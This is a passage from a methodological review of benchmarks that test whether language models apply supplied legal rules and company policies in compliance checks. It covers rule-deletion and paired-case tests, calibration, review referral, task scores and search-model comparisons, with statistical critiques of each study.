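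Claude Sonnet 4 filtered the scenarios, and a legal expert found 46 of 50 sampled labels correct. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, so small differences between high scores may not mean much. The distractions seem to work, since Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 38.6% of the time when it judged the scenarios without the clauses.

Singh and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which scored between 34.5% and 56.8%. LLaMA-8B scored lowest, and its score equals the share of compliant cases in the test set (380 of 1,100). Its F1, averaged over the three verdicts, was only 17.5%, so it almost certainly answered "compliant" nearly every time. The models were far too small to support Singh and colleagues' description of the results as a fundamental challenge for state-of-the-art models.

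After training on other ACE scenarios, all five models scored between 73.9% and 78.9%. Some of this gain probably comes from learning how GPT-4o writes such scenarios, because the gains on other tests were much smaller. On questions about the AI Act, Qwen-7B improved from 74.1% to 76.8%, and LLaMA-8B fell from 62.1% to 59.5%. ACE supplies the relevant clauses, so it doesn't test whether a model can find an exception elsewhere in a long contract.

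### A trial on real loan applications

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) reports a trial at Erste Bank in Austria in which Claude Opus 4.8 checked real loan applications from companies against the bank's lending policy. The model first turned the 50-page policy into separate rules. It did this five times and extracted 34 to 36 rules each time, always including the 16 that an expert considered critical. Voboril kept 36 rules and checked each against 11 applications, for a total of 396 checks.

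| Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant, or the rule doesn't apply | 290 |
| Policy exception | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Manual review required | 2 |

A policy exception is a departure from policy that the bank may allow but staff must record. The 11 applications had 13 known exceptions, and the model marked 11 of those exceptions correctly, a recall of 85%. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 96%.

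The two misses had different causes. In one, the model misinterpreted what it had to report. It identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, the application listed covenants (conditions the borrower must meet) from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't determine whether they also covered the new one.

The model also found exceptions that staff had not recorded, such as missing collateral, and an environmental risk section left blank. A benchmark that treated the bank's records as complete would have counted these as false alarms, so an expert should examine such disagreements first. Some findings also need careful reading. The model correctly reported that an industry analysis was absent, but the analysis was absent because the model had not received all the documents.

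Voboril and an expert examined only selected findings, because checking them all would have taken too long. The trial therefore estimates recall but not precision. The model raised some false alarms and tended to flag too much. In total, 106 checks gave a result other than "compliant", or nearly ten per application. Some of these concern the same issue under different rules, but staff still have to look at them.

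### Weighing a missed violation against a false alarm

Voboril considers over-flagging better than overlooking violations. This is probably right for a bank, because a false alarm takes some staff time, while a missed exception could contribute to a bad loan. But the argument depends on how many false alarms there are, which the trial didn't measure. If most alarms are false, staff may also stop taking them seriously. For a regulator, however, a false alarm could start an investigation of a firm that did nothing wrong.

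F1 is not enough to choose between the two imaginary checkers, because it gives a missed violation and a false alarm the same weight. It is better to estimate how much harm each kind of error does. B misses three fewer violations than A but raises 14 more false alarms, so B is the better choice if a missed violation does more than about 4.7 times (14/3) as much harm as a false alarm, even though A has higher accuracy and F1.

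If the model gives a probability that a case violates the rule, the same costs determine when to raise an alarm. An alarm is worthwhile when the probability exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed violation)

If a missed violation costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the system should flag every case with a probability above 10%.

This only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases the model gives a 10% chance of being violations are violations. In Principle-Bench, the model's raw probabilities were off by 22 to 27 percentage points on average. After Sarkar adjusted them using 20 labelled scenarios, the average gap fell to 4 to 10 points. This correction takes little work, but a tester should repeat it for each rule and whenever the model changes.

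### Letting the model ask for review

A "needs review" option lets the system avoid guessing when a mistake would be serious, but a model may not use it well. At Erste Bank, the model flagged only two of 396 checks for manual review. It did not flag the application with the unclear covenants, where a question to the account manager could have prevented the miss.

A model can also make the opposite mistake of referring too many cases for human review, and still score well on common metrics. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested 13 methods on 600 questions about company policies, all with the same small model. According to the gold answers, 453 of the questions require human review. The best method had an F1 of 0.855 for deciding which questions to refer. Referring every question would have scored 0.860, but people would have had to review all 600.

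The overall accuracy in this test is also misleading. Adding fixed rules that could override the model raised overall accuracy from 53.8% to 61.2%, but the gain came from 150 cases about conflicting policies, all of which have the gold answer "needs review". On the other 450 cases, the rules lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%.

A tester should therefore report how many cases the system decides by itself and how many of those it gets wrong, with missed violations and false alarms listed separately. Suppose Checker A, which made 22 mistakes in 100 cases, may now refer 25 of those cases to a person. If the 25 include 16 of its mistakes, it makes six mistakes on the other 75, an accuracy of 92%. If it picked the 25 at random, it would refer only five or six of its mistakes, and its accuracy on the rest would still be about 78%. To make this comparison, the tester has to record the verdict the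 system would have given on each case it refers.

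## Checking whether the verdict depends on the rule

A model can give the right verdict without using the rule in its prompt. It may have learned a similar law in training, or the description of the case may reveal the answer. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the model used the rule. This matters when a company adds its own rule or a legislature amends the law, because the model may keep giving the old answer.

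In the clinic case, the report after 96 hours was on time only because of section 9. If a tester deletes that section and leaves the facts unchanged, the verdict should change to "violates". A model that still answers "complies" probably wasn't relying on section 9.

Rule sensitivity is how often a verdict changes when the tester deletes, replaces or reverses the supplied rule and keeps the case the same. A high rate isn't always good, because some changes should leave the verdict as it was:

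| Change to the rulebook | Right verdict on the clinic |
|---|---|
| None | Complies |
| Delete section 9 | Violates |
| Cut the 120 hours in section 9 to 90 | Violates |
| Move section 9 to the top | Complies |
| Delete section 2 | Complies |
| Replace the rulebook with rules on advertising | Not applicable |
| Delete the whole rulebook | None, since there is no rule to apply |

Deleting section 2 makes it doubtful whether locked records count as a data loss, but the report was on time in any case.

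### Where the cases and labels came from

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu and colleagues ran such a test on 3,946 cases from OmniCompliance-100K. How Hu and colleagues built that dataset affects what the results mean. Their search agent, Grok-4.1, had to find eight to ten real examples for each rule. For each example, it described the background in neutral words, recorded the outcome separately, and labelled the case "complies" or "violates".

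Three PhD students in computational linguistics then rated how relevant the rule was to the case in each of 2,220 rule-case pairs. They did not check whether the label was right.

Some of Hu and colleagues' published examples are doubtful. One labels Mistral AI's thin safety documentation from 2023 and 2024 as a violation of California's SB 53, which did not take effect until 2026. The "rule" it cites is a passage explaining why the legislature wanted mandatory reporting, so it imposes no duty. In another example, about a bank's slow replies to investigators, the background states that the replies exceeded the standard time limits, so a reader can guess "violates" without seeing any rule.

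### Deleting, swapping and negating the rule

Sadhu and colleagues picked 20 domains, including the GDPR, the AI Act, financial rules and the policies of companies such as GitHub. They drew 200 cases from each, half of them violations where possible, except for one domain that had only 146. Five open-weight models received a rule and a case and had to answer "compliant" or "non-compliant". The researchers then repeated the test with three changes to the rule:

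- **Delete.** The space for the rule is empty.
- **Swap.** A rule from another domain, chosen at random, takes its place.
- **Negate.** "Must" and "shall" become "must not" and "shall not". Only about 1,060 of the cases had a rule with one of these words.

| Model | Accuracy with rule (%) | Accuracy, rule deleted (%) | Changed after deletion (%) | Changed after swap (%) | Changed after negation (%) | Changed overall (%) |
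|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 91.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9 | 87.5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3 | 91.6 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3 | 90.7 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The four general-purpose models were right about 90% of the time, but their verdicts changed in only 7% to 9% of the tests. Deleting the rule lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by 3.4 points, the largest drop, and made two models slightly more accurate.

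The models' accuracy with the rule deleted is the most solid finding here, because it doesn't depend on what the verdict should be under an altered rule. About half of the cases were violations, so guessing would score around 50%. The models scored 87.5% to 91.6% from the case alone, so a score of 90% on this dataset is not evidence that a model used the rule.

The study doesn't establish whether the models remembered the law or picked up clues in the wording, but Hu and colleagues' results suggest they picked up clues. In their benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B scored 88.6 on F1 averaged over the two verdicts, while Grok-4.1 scored 85.6, even though Grok-4.1 had chosen the labels. Qwen2.5-3B is a very small model and is unlikely to know the law better than Grok-4.1.

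Llama-Guard-3-8B is a safety filter trained on 14 fixed categories of harmful content. Sadhu and colleagues gave it the regulatory rule in place of those categories. It answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time, so its low sensitivity is mostly because it wasn't trained for this task.

### The objection that the cases are too easy

If deleting the rule rarely changes a model's verdicts, this may mean only that most of the cases are obvious. When a company has leaked customers' medical records and ignored the regulator's letters, anyone would suspect a violation without reading the law, and a competent lawyer would give the same verdict with or without the rule.

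Sadhu and colleagues tried to answer this by selecting, for each model, the cases where the rule seemed to matter because the model was right with it and wrong without it. They checked how often the other two changes altered the verdict on these cases. "Expected" in the table is how often the verdict would change if the verdicts before and after the change were unrelated, given how often the model gives each verdict.

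| Model | Cases selected | Changed after swap (%) | Expected (%) | Changed after negation (%) | Expected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 132 | 78.0 | 66.9 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 187 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 47.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 120 | 75.0 | 66.5 | 38.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 74.5 | 69.5 | 51.6 | 55.2 |

Llama-Guard-3-8B changed its verdict on all 49 of its selected cases after a swap, but its expected rate was also 100%. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that models' verdicts track the rule closely on cases where deleting it matters, and that accuracy can't be used to identify those cases.

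The second half of that conclusion is sound, but the first is much weaker than the 73% to 100% range makes it look, because the way cases were selected nearly guarantees a high rate. In every selected case, the model's verdict had already changed when the right rule was removed. A swap also removes the right rule, so the verdict will usually change again. Cases where the model was unsure would pass the selection too, since almost any edit to the prompt could change its verdict. Only Llama-3.1-8B was clearly above its expected rate.

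Negation is a better test of whether a model follows what the rule requires, because it reverses the rule's duty but keeps the rule in the prompt. On the selected cases, negation changed only a third to a half of the verdicts, and no model exceeded its expected rate. This evidence is weak because only 31 to 53 of each model's selected cases had a word to negate.

The selected cases also make up only 2% to 5% of the total for each general-purpose model, and just six cases were on all four models' lists. If the need for the rule depended mainly on the case, the lists should overlap far more. A convincing control would have lawyers decide which cases depend on the rule before any model sees them.

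### Other reasons for caution

The standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule. This limit cuts off Article 33(1) of the GDPR in the middle of its exception for harmless breaches. Headings take up some of those characters, about a hundred in the AI Act rule that Hu and colleagues print. If the decisive words came after the cut, the test can't show that the model ignored them, because they weren't in the prompt. Some negated prompts may even have been identical to the originals.

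An unchanged verdict can also be legally correct. Negating section 4 of the clinic's rulebook gives "must not report a data loss within 72 hours". The clinic reported after 96 hours, so on section 4 alone it complies with the negated rule. After a swap, the right answer is usually "not applicable", which the models weren't allowed to give. Sadhu and colleagues state that their measure records whether a verdict changed, not whether it should have.

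None of the five models tested was a closed commercial model. Four had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all five are old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems.

The rates also vary with the dataset. For Llama-3.3-70B, Sadhu and colleagues measured an overall sensitivity of 0.081 on OmniCompliance-100K, 0.255 on two LegalBench tasks and 0.318 on ContractNLI. The LegalBench figure is hard to interpret because the model's accuracy there was 49.7%, about the same as guessing. On ContractNLI it was 78.6% accurate, and they consider this the cleaner case. But the "rule" they deleted there was the statement to be checked against the contract. Deleting it removes the question itself, so a higher rate is unsurprising and doesn't show that the model relies more on rules in contracts.

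### Asking the model to quote the rule first

As a remedy, Sadhu and colleagues had models copy out the most relevant clause before giving a verdict, but found no significant improvement for any model. The new prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.8 points on the cases where Llama-3.3-70B's verdict had never changed.

This is a fair warning against assuming that a model relied on a rule because it quoted it. But it doesn't fully test the remedy, because Sadhu and colleagues measured accuracy, and the two Llama models were already right on about 92% of these cases. The new prompt also supplied the whole rule instead of 300 characters, so any change in accuracy may not be due to quoting alone. Testing whether quoting makes verdicts follow the rule would require deleting or altering the rule under the new prompt too.

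### Removing only the clause that decides the case

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested models that screen chatbot conversations against a list of rules. It took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, so the correct verdict was known to change from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%.

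Removing the entire list lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points, far more than in OmniCompliance-100K. The right verdict is evidently harder to infer from these conversations alone, which makes them better for testing compliance.

Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules, which should not affect the verdicts, but DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Its verdicts depended on the order of the rules, yet often stayed the same when the relevant rule was removed. A tester who measured only how often verdicts change could mistake sensitivity to rule order for a strength.

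### Paired cases

A tester can also keep the rule and change one fact. In the clinic's case, one version has nine staff and the other ten, and both clinics report after 96 hours. Only the first complies. The two descriptions are otherwise identical, so their tone or vocabulary can't reveal the answer. A model that always gives the same verdict gets half of the answers right but never both in a pair, and a model that guesses at random gets both right in about a quarter of pairs. The share of pairs with both answers right is therefore more informative than accuracy on single answers.

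*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) made both kinds of edit to Chinese criminal cases. Some edits changed a decisive fact, such as whether the defendant acted intentionally, and should have changed which statutes applied. Others added misleading material, such as an irrelevant expert opinion, and should have left the applicable statutes the same.

GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its answer when a decisive fact changed, but it kept the same answer in only 6% of cases when irrelevant material was added. The second test is strict, because the answer is a whole set of statutes and one extra statute counts as a change. Some of the additions were also deliberate attempts to manipulate the model. Even so, the 6% result makes the 0.74 look much less impressive. Chen and colleagues' 0.74 measure counts any change of answer, right or wrong, so a test should also count how often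 the new answer is correct. GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 on their separate measure of correct statutes.

The pair can also consist of one case and two rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) asks models for verdicts on the same image under policies that require opposite decisions. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test on Chinese environmental enforcement, gives models the same facts with an original provision and an altered one. The five best models scored between 69.9 and 77.6 out of 100 on this task, with GPT-5.5 at 76.9. Recent models do respond to changes in a rule when the task is built around such changes, but not reliably.

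A verdict may also properly depend on more than the rule's wording. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), models judged short stories in which a rule's text and purpose could conflict, and both affected their verdicts. When the purpose conflicts with the wording in a test pair, a lawyer needs to decide the gold answer.

### Amended and invented rules

Real amendments make useful test cases because a model that answers from memory may give the old verdict. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law. GPT-5.2 answered every case correctly in two categories of settled law, but only seven of the ten cases involving a 2018 amendment and related developments. Perplexity got six of those ten right and Meta AI got five. Ten cases are too few to rank the chatbots reliably, but all three did worse on them than on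 settled law.

*TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes a similar finding from LawShift, a benchmark on amended statutes, where models reverted to outdated law. Few tests would detect this error. Of the 53 legal benchmarks that *NitiBench+* examined, 44 cite statutes in their gold answers, but none scores models on which version of the law they used.

Invented statutes are a stronger check, since no model can have memorised them. The idea comes from *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023), which began by testing GPT-3 on SARA, a set of 376 questions about nine sections of US tax law. On 100 yes/no test questions, GPT-3's best result was 71% with the statute in the prompt, and the same prompt without the statute scored 38%. With ten worked examples in the prompt, however, it scored 57% whether or not the statute was included. GPT-3 could also identify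 eight of the nine sections from their wording alone, so it was unclear how much its imperfect memory of them was helping or misleading it.

The researchers therefore wrote a program that generates statutes from made-up words. One statute defines a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", then defines those words using other made-up words. The researchers told the model that Alexis was a "portle" and asked whether a given subsection applied to her. GPT-3 got 78% right on the simplest statutes. With two solved examples, it got 100% right on those but only 81% on the largest. Before it saw solved examples, nearly all its errors on the made-up words came from applying a subsection that didn't apply.

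Those results are old, and current models would probably find such short definitions easy. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) later tested models including GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SARA's hardest questions. o3 scored best on the 35 tax calculations, with 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best on the 30 yes/no questions, with an average F1 of 70.0. These scores can't be compared with GPT-3's 71%, because Dou and colleagues chose the questions for their difficulty and the margins of error are about 16 points either way. SARA's sections are also lightly edited versions of real law, so a model's memory of the original text can still interfere with its answers.

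Made-up words prevent a model from answering from memory, but they also remove the ordinary meanings that interpretation depends on. An invented rulebook in normal English, like the clinic's, keeps those meanings, but a rule may happen to match a real one, as section 4's 72-hour limit does. The tester can detect reliance on the real law by choosing a number that conflicts with it. Suppose section 4 allowed only 48 hours and a hospital reported after 60. A model that relied on the GDPR would answer "complies", but the correct verdict under the rulebook is "violates".

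### The case-only baseline

The easiest check is a closed-book run, which gives the model the cases without the rules. If the score hardly drops, the score with the rules isn't evidence that the model applies them. In AIReg-Bench, for example, GPT-4o still agreed fairly well with the experts when it wasn't given the articles. The prompt for this run should state that no rule is supplied and ask for the most likely verdict, because a question about "the stated rule" makes no sense when there isn't one.

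A high case-only score may mean that the model remembers the law, in which case the tester can alter the rule so that memory gives the wrong answer. If the score is high because the wording of the cases reveals the verdict, someone has to rewrite the cases.

A simple program that only counts words can help to tell these apart. The tester trains it on some of the labelled cases and tries it on the rest. The program can't apply the rule, so a good score suggests that the wording of the cases is enough to predict the labels. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), from the same team as *Verdict Without the Rule*, compares compliance detectors with baselines of this kind and concludes that the detectors respond more to a general impression of risk than to how a rule applies to a case.

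### A procedure for test builders

1. **Choose cases that turn on one clause.** Have a lawyer name that clause and confirm the verdict. Don't select cases by how the tested model reacts to deletion.
2. **Write three variants of each case.** Delete or alter the decisive clause in the first, change the decisive fact in the second, and make a harmless change in the third, such as reordering the clauses or deleting one that doesn't matter.
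3. **Set a gold answer for every variant in advance.** Allow "not applicable" and "missing information" where they fit. Include changes from "violates" to "complies" as well as the reverse, or a model that leans towards one verdict will look sensitive to the rule.
4. **Check the finished prompts.** The full clause should be there, and the altered words should actually differ from the original.
5. **Run the cases without any rules.** Compare the score with that of always giving the most common verdict, and rewrite cases whose wording gives the answer away.
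6. **Repeat the original prompts unchanged.** If 5% of verdicts change from one run to the next, a sensitivity of 7% is hardly more than noise.
7. **Count complete pairs.** Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 original cases right, and 60 of those 90 are also right after the decisive clause changes. Its accuracy on the originals is 90%, but it followed the rule through the change in only 60% of pairs, give or take about ten points with a sample of this size.
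8. **Report harmless changes separately.** If the same model also changes its verdict in 25 of 100 cases where only the order of the clauses differs, some of its 60 correct pairs are probably luck.
9. **Test the system that people will use.** A different prompt or search step can cut off or leave out the decisive clause, so the builder should repeat the test whenever either one changes.

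## Comparing the tasks and finding where an error began

Many benchmarks report a separate score for each task, but the lowest score doesn't always show the model's weakest skill. If a model scores 75% on interpretation and 60% on compliance judgment, it may be worse at judging compliance, but the compliance questions may also be harder to get right by guessing, or the judge may mark them more strictly. Comparing two models on one task is safer because both face the same questions and marking.

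Separate scores also don't show where a particular mistake began. A model that wrongly labels the clinic's report as late may have failed to find section 9, misread "fewer than ten staff" or miscounted the hours. To find out which, a tester has to keep the case the same and change one stage at a time.

### Three task scores in POLIS-Bench

POLIS-Bench gives one score for clause retrieval and interpretation together, one for solution generation and one for compliance judgment. Yang and colleagues collected recent policies from official websites and cut the long ones into pieces, which gave them 500 Chinese and 500 English texts. A language model then wrote questions of all three types about each text. The researchers split the 3,058 items at random into 2,500 for training and 558 for testing.

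Eleven general-purpose models, now old, answered the test questions. Each answer was scored by its cosine similarity to the gold answer, and an LLM judge, QwQ-32B, marked it pass or fail. An answer passes if its main idea agrees with the gold answer, the gold answer supports its key details, and it adds nothing the gold answer doesn't cover.

Across the 11 models, similarity and accuracy have a weak negative correlation of about −0.15. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity (0.71) but the lowest accuracy (0.40), while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy (0.77) and a similarity of 0.65. Yang and colleagues think some open models get high similarity by repeating policy text without doing what the question asks.

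The formula makes this worse because it averages the similarity between every sentence of the answer and every sentence of the gold answer, so completeness adds little to the score. If a gold answer on the clinic has two sentences with a similarity of 0.4, a perfect copy scores (1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 4, or 0.7. An answer that repeats only the first sentence scores (1 + 0.4) / 2, which is also 0.7.

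### Whether compliance judgment is the hardest task

Yang and colleagues conclude that compliance judgment is significantly harder than the other two tasks. The table shows their accuracy scores, in percent, averaged over the seven models that reason at length before answering, the four chat models that answer directly, and all 11 models.

| Texts | Models | Retrieval and interpretation | Solutions | Compliance |
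|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Reasoning | 59.9 | 63.9 | 60.6 |
| Chinese | Chat | 56.0 | 44.8 | 48.8 |
| Chinese | All | 58.5 | 56.9 | 56.3 |
| English | Reasoning | 68.6 | 68.3 | 61.9 |
| English | Chat | 59.3 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| English | All | 65.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 |

On the Chinese texts, the three overall averages are within about two points of one another. The reasoning models did worst on retrieval and interpretation, and the chat models did worst on solutions, so compliance comes last only when the two groups are pooled. The English texts give the claim more support, but nearly all of the gap comes from the reasoning models.

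Chance could account for much of that gap. If the 558 test items are spread evenly, there are about 93 for each task in each language. The standard error of a score, which is roughly how far it would typically move with a different sample of questions, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 93) = 0.05

or 5 points for a model that gets 60% right. For the difference between two such scores it is about 7 points, so one model's results on two tasks can easily differ by 10 points through the choice of questions alone.

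The paper's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on, which scored 74% on English retrieval and 56% on English compliance. That 18-point drop is the largest among the 22 pairs of scores (11 models in two languages), and the same model scored 65% on both tasks on the Chinese texts.

Averaging over 11 models removes only part of the uncertainty, because all the models answer the same questions and a few unusually hard ones lower every score together. If two models' results on the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the average for a task would still have a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between two tasks would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is close to the English gap of 4 to 5 points. In Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues account for this by estimating the uncertainty from repeated new samples of questions, keeping all 13 models'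 results on each question together.

Differences between models on one task can be much clearer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84% on Chinese solutions and GPT-4.1 scored 58%, a gap of about four standard errors. A buyer could rely on that result if the judge marks fairly.

### What the POLIS-Bench questions ask

The compliance items in POLIS-Bench are open questions that a judge marks against a text, and they don't require a verdict such as "complies" or "violates". In one published example, the policy mentions compliance requirements without stating them, and the model has to identify what is missing. Two models invented a clause about data privacy. This is a useful test of whether a model makes up rules, but not of whether it can decide if someone has broken one.

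In the printed example of solution generation, the model has to say what measures the law requires technology companies to take to popularise science, which is a question about what a clause means. If many items are like this, the three tasks differ more in their style of question than in the abilities they test, so similar average scores are to be expected.

The same example raises doubts about the marking. The law requires companies to carry out activities for the public, using the word "shall", and separately encourages them to open their laboratories. Yang and colleagues present an answer from one of the models they trained as an improvement because it quotes the text closely. The question was about what the law requires, but the answer, as printed, quotes only what the law encourages. For the clinic, this would be like answering a question about the reporting duty with a clause that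 recommends backups.

### An 8B model that rose to 96%

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 2,500 training items. Its accuracy on the three tasks rose from 55%, 53% and 51% to 96%, 95% and 96%. The best general model scored 77%. Two features of the test are reasons for caution about concluding that a small model can replace a large one.

The first is leakage, the problem ObliQA had when its training and test questions came from the same documents. There are about three items per text, and the split was random. A test item avoids sharing its text with a training item only if the other two items on that text also landed in the test set. The chance of that is

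(557 / 3,057) × (556 / 3,056) = 0.033

so about 97% of test items share a text with at least one training item. The true overlap may be even higher, because some texts are pieces of one long policy.

The other problem is that the judge, QwQ-32B, may favour Qwen3-8B's way of writing, since both models come from Alibaba's Qwen team. Yang and colleagues also trained a Llama-based DeepSeek model on the same items, and its results give some reason to suspect this bias. Its answers were much closer in wording to the gold answers than the trained Qwen model's, with an average similarity of 0.84 against 0.67, but its accuracy was lower, at about 73%. This is only weak evidence, because the Qwen model was also better before training.

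Some of the improvement is probably real but narrow. The judge gives a failing grade to answers that add material, and the trained models learned to give short answers close to the source. Qwen3-8B scored 37% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, both before and after training, so there is no sign that its general reasoning improved.

To measure how much the model learned, a tester should keep all items from one original policy together, in either the training set or the test set, and have lawyers or a judge model from another family mark a sample of the answers. Testing the trained model on questions by a different author would also help, because a model can learn a question-writer's habits even when the two sets share no text.

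### Two other ways of dividing the work

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyBench, a set of about 21,000 questions on Chinese and US policies. The questions fall into three levels based on the kind of thinking they require. Memorization questions ask for facts such as the date an agreement took effect. Understanding questions are about a policy's aims, the people it affects and the institutions involved. Application questions require a calculation, a decision in a scenario or an explanation of a conflict between aims.

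The scores rise from level to level. These are averages over the 11 models tested:

| Level | Chinese policies (%) | US policies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 51.0 | 54.1 |
| Understanding | 58.2 | 63.4 |
| Application | 73.9 | 69.7 |

Models scored lower on memorization than on the higher-level questions, which is surprising if applying a rule is expected to be the hardest step. Bao and colleagues suggest that models recall exact facts from training unreliably but learn to reason in later training. That is plausible, but it would make the memorization score weak evidence of whether a model could find the same fact in a document. Four experts who had the policies in front of them scored in the same order (82%, 88% and 90%), so the higher-level questions may be easier in some ways.

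The levels are also scored differently. The first two have only multiple-choice and true/false questions. Application adds open questions, which are worth up to 5 points each, while a multiple-choice question is worth 1. If a model gets 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions right and averages 4 out of 5 on 100 open ones, its score is (60 + 400) / (100 + 500), or 77%. Partial credit on the open questions can therefore raise the application score well above the share of answers that are fully right.

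Some gold answers need checking too. One sample question is about how much the local government pays for a $2 million project with an 80% federal share and a 1.91% cost increase. The gold answer is $7,640, which is the local share of the increase alone. The local share of the whole project would be $407,640, so a model that took the question literally would be marked wrong.

The choice of question writer can affect scores more than the level does. In a separate experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 84% when three models supplied the questions and wrong options, 49% when GPT-4o alone supplied them, and 89% when Qwen-3 alone did. A benchmark that used a different writer for each task could therefore produce a large gap between tasks that is unrelated to the abilities it is meant to compare.

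Bao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but they kept all questions about one policy on the same side of the split. The model gained between 0.5 and 12 percentage points, depending on the level and country, compared with more than 40 in POLIS-Bench. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. Where the model gained 12 points, it started at 23%, which is less than guessing among four options would give, so part of that gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected format.

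*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) covers four tasks on the EU's AI Act: classifying a system's risk level, finding the relevant articles, listing obligations and answering questions. The researchers had a language model write 339 scenarios, each for a risk level chosen in advance. They report results only for classification, so we can't yet tell from the benchmark which task is hardest.

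Within that task, the system they tested did well on prohibited and high-risk scenarios, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.85. It scored 0.65 on limited risk and 0.45 on minimal risk, where it recognised only 29% of the cases. Davvetas and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the Act's less clear definitions of these two levels. Their own definition of limited risk may add to the confusion, because it relies partly on Article 10, which applies to high-risk systems in the Act.

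The article lists have a similar weakness. One scenario describes a hidden-audio system that influences shoppers without their knowledge, which Article 5 prohibits. Its gold list contains Article 5 and four others, including Article 27, which requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess how those systems affect people's rights. A search that returned only Article 5 would find the article that decides the case but have a recall of 1/5. Davvetas and colleagues say legal experts still need to validate the data.

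These three benchmarks don't support a common ranking of the tasks. Compliance scored lowest by a small margin in POLIS-Bench, application scored highest by a clear margin in PolicyBench, and the AI Act benchmark has a score for only one task. Ranking the tasks would require a test with the same cases, answer format and kind of marking for all of them.

### Scoring the answer and the citation together

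Scoring the same answer in two ways tells us more about an error than scoring answers to unrelated questions. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) does this with 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exam, each with a correct option and a governing provision. Four models had to reason step by step, and they often cited the law without being asked to.

In criminal law, 24% to 42% of responses gave the right answer without citing the governing provision, depending on the model. Another 15% to 22% cited the provision but gave the wrong answer. Scoring only the chosen options would have counted the first group as fully correct, while scoring only the citations would have given credit to the second.

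In the clinic example, the two failures need different fixes. If a model cites section 9 but labels the report late, it probably misapplied the clause. If it answers "complies" but cites only section 4, nobody can check the verdict from the citation, and the model may have guessed. A tester should publish the number of answers in each of the four combinations of right or wrong verdict and cited or missing relevant clause, because separate averages for verdicts and clauses don't show how often an answer gets both right.

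A citation still doesn't prove that the model used the clause. When Liao told the models that they could leave out an article number if unsure, three of them cited articles in about 5% of their responses to civil-law questions, down from between 71% and 90%, yet their accuracy changed by less than a point. The models in this study are fairly small, and multiple-choice questions let a model eliminate options without knowing the rule, so the mismatch may be less common in open answers from stronger systems. Some of the "missing" provisions may also be valid alternatives that the gold list leaves out.

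### Swapping the search model and the language model

If a tester changes both the search and the language model, an improvement could come from either. *Legal RAG Bench* avoids this problem by testing every combination of three search models and two language models. Butler and Butler wrote 100 questions on criminal law and gave each a gold answer and one gold passage from a collection of 4,876. They worded each question as differently as possible from its passage, so that a search could not rely on shared words.

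The judge, GPT-5.2, decided whether each answer was correct and whether the retrieved passages supported it. The table gives the results in percent.

| Search model | Gold passage found | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Supported, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Supported, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52 | 77 | 76 | 96 | 87 |
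| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53 | 75 | 73 | 92 | 82 |

Changing the search model raised average correctness from 74% to 94%, while changing the language model made a difference of less than two percentage points. There was no statistical evidence that the benefit of better search depended on the language model. However, GPT-5.2 gave unsupported answers about ten percentage points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro with the two weaker search models, while there was no clear difference with Kanon 2. Testing the language models with only one search model would not have shown this pattern.

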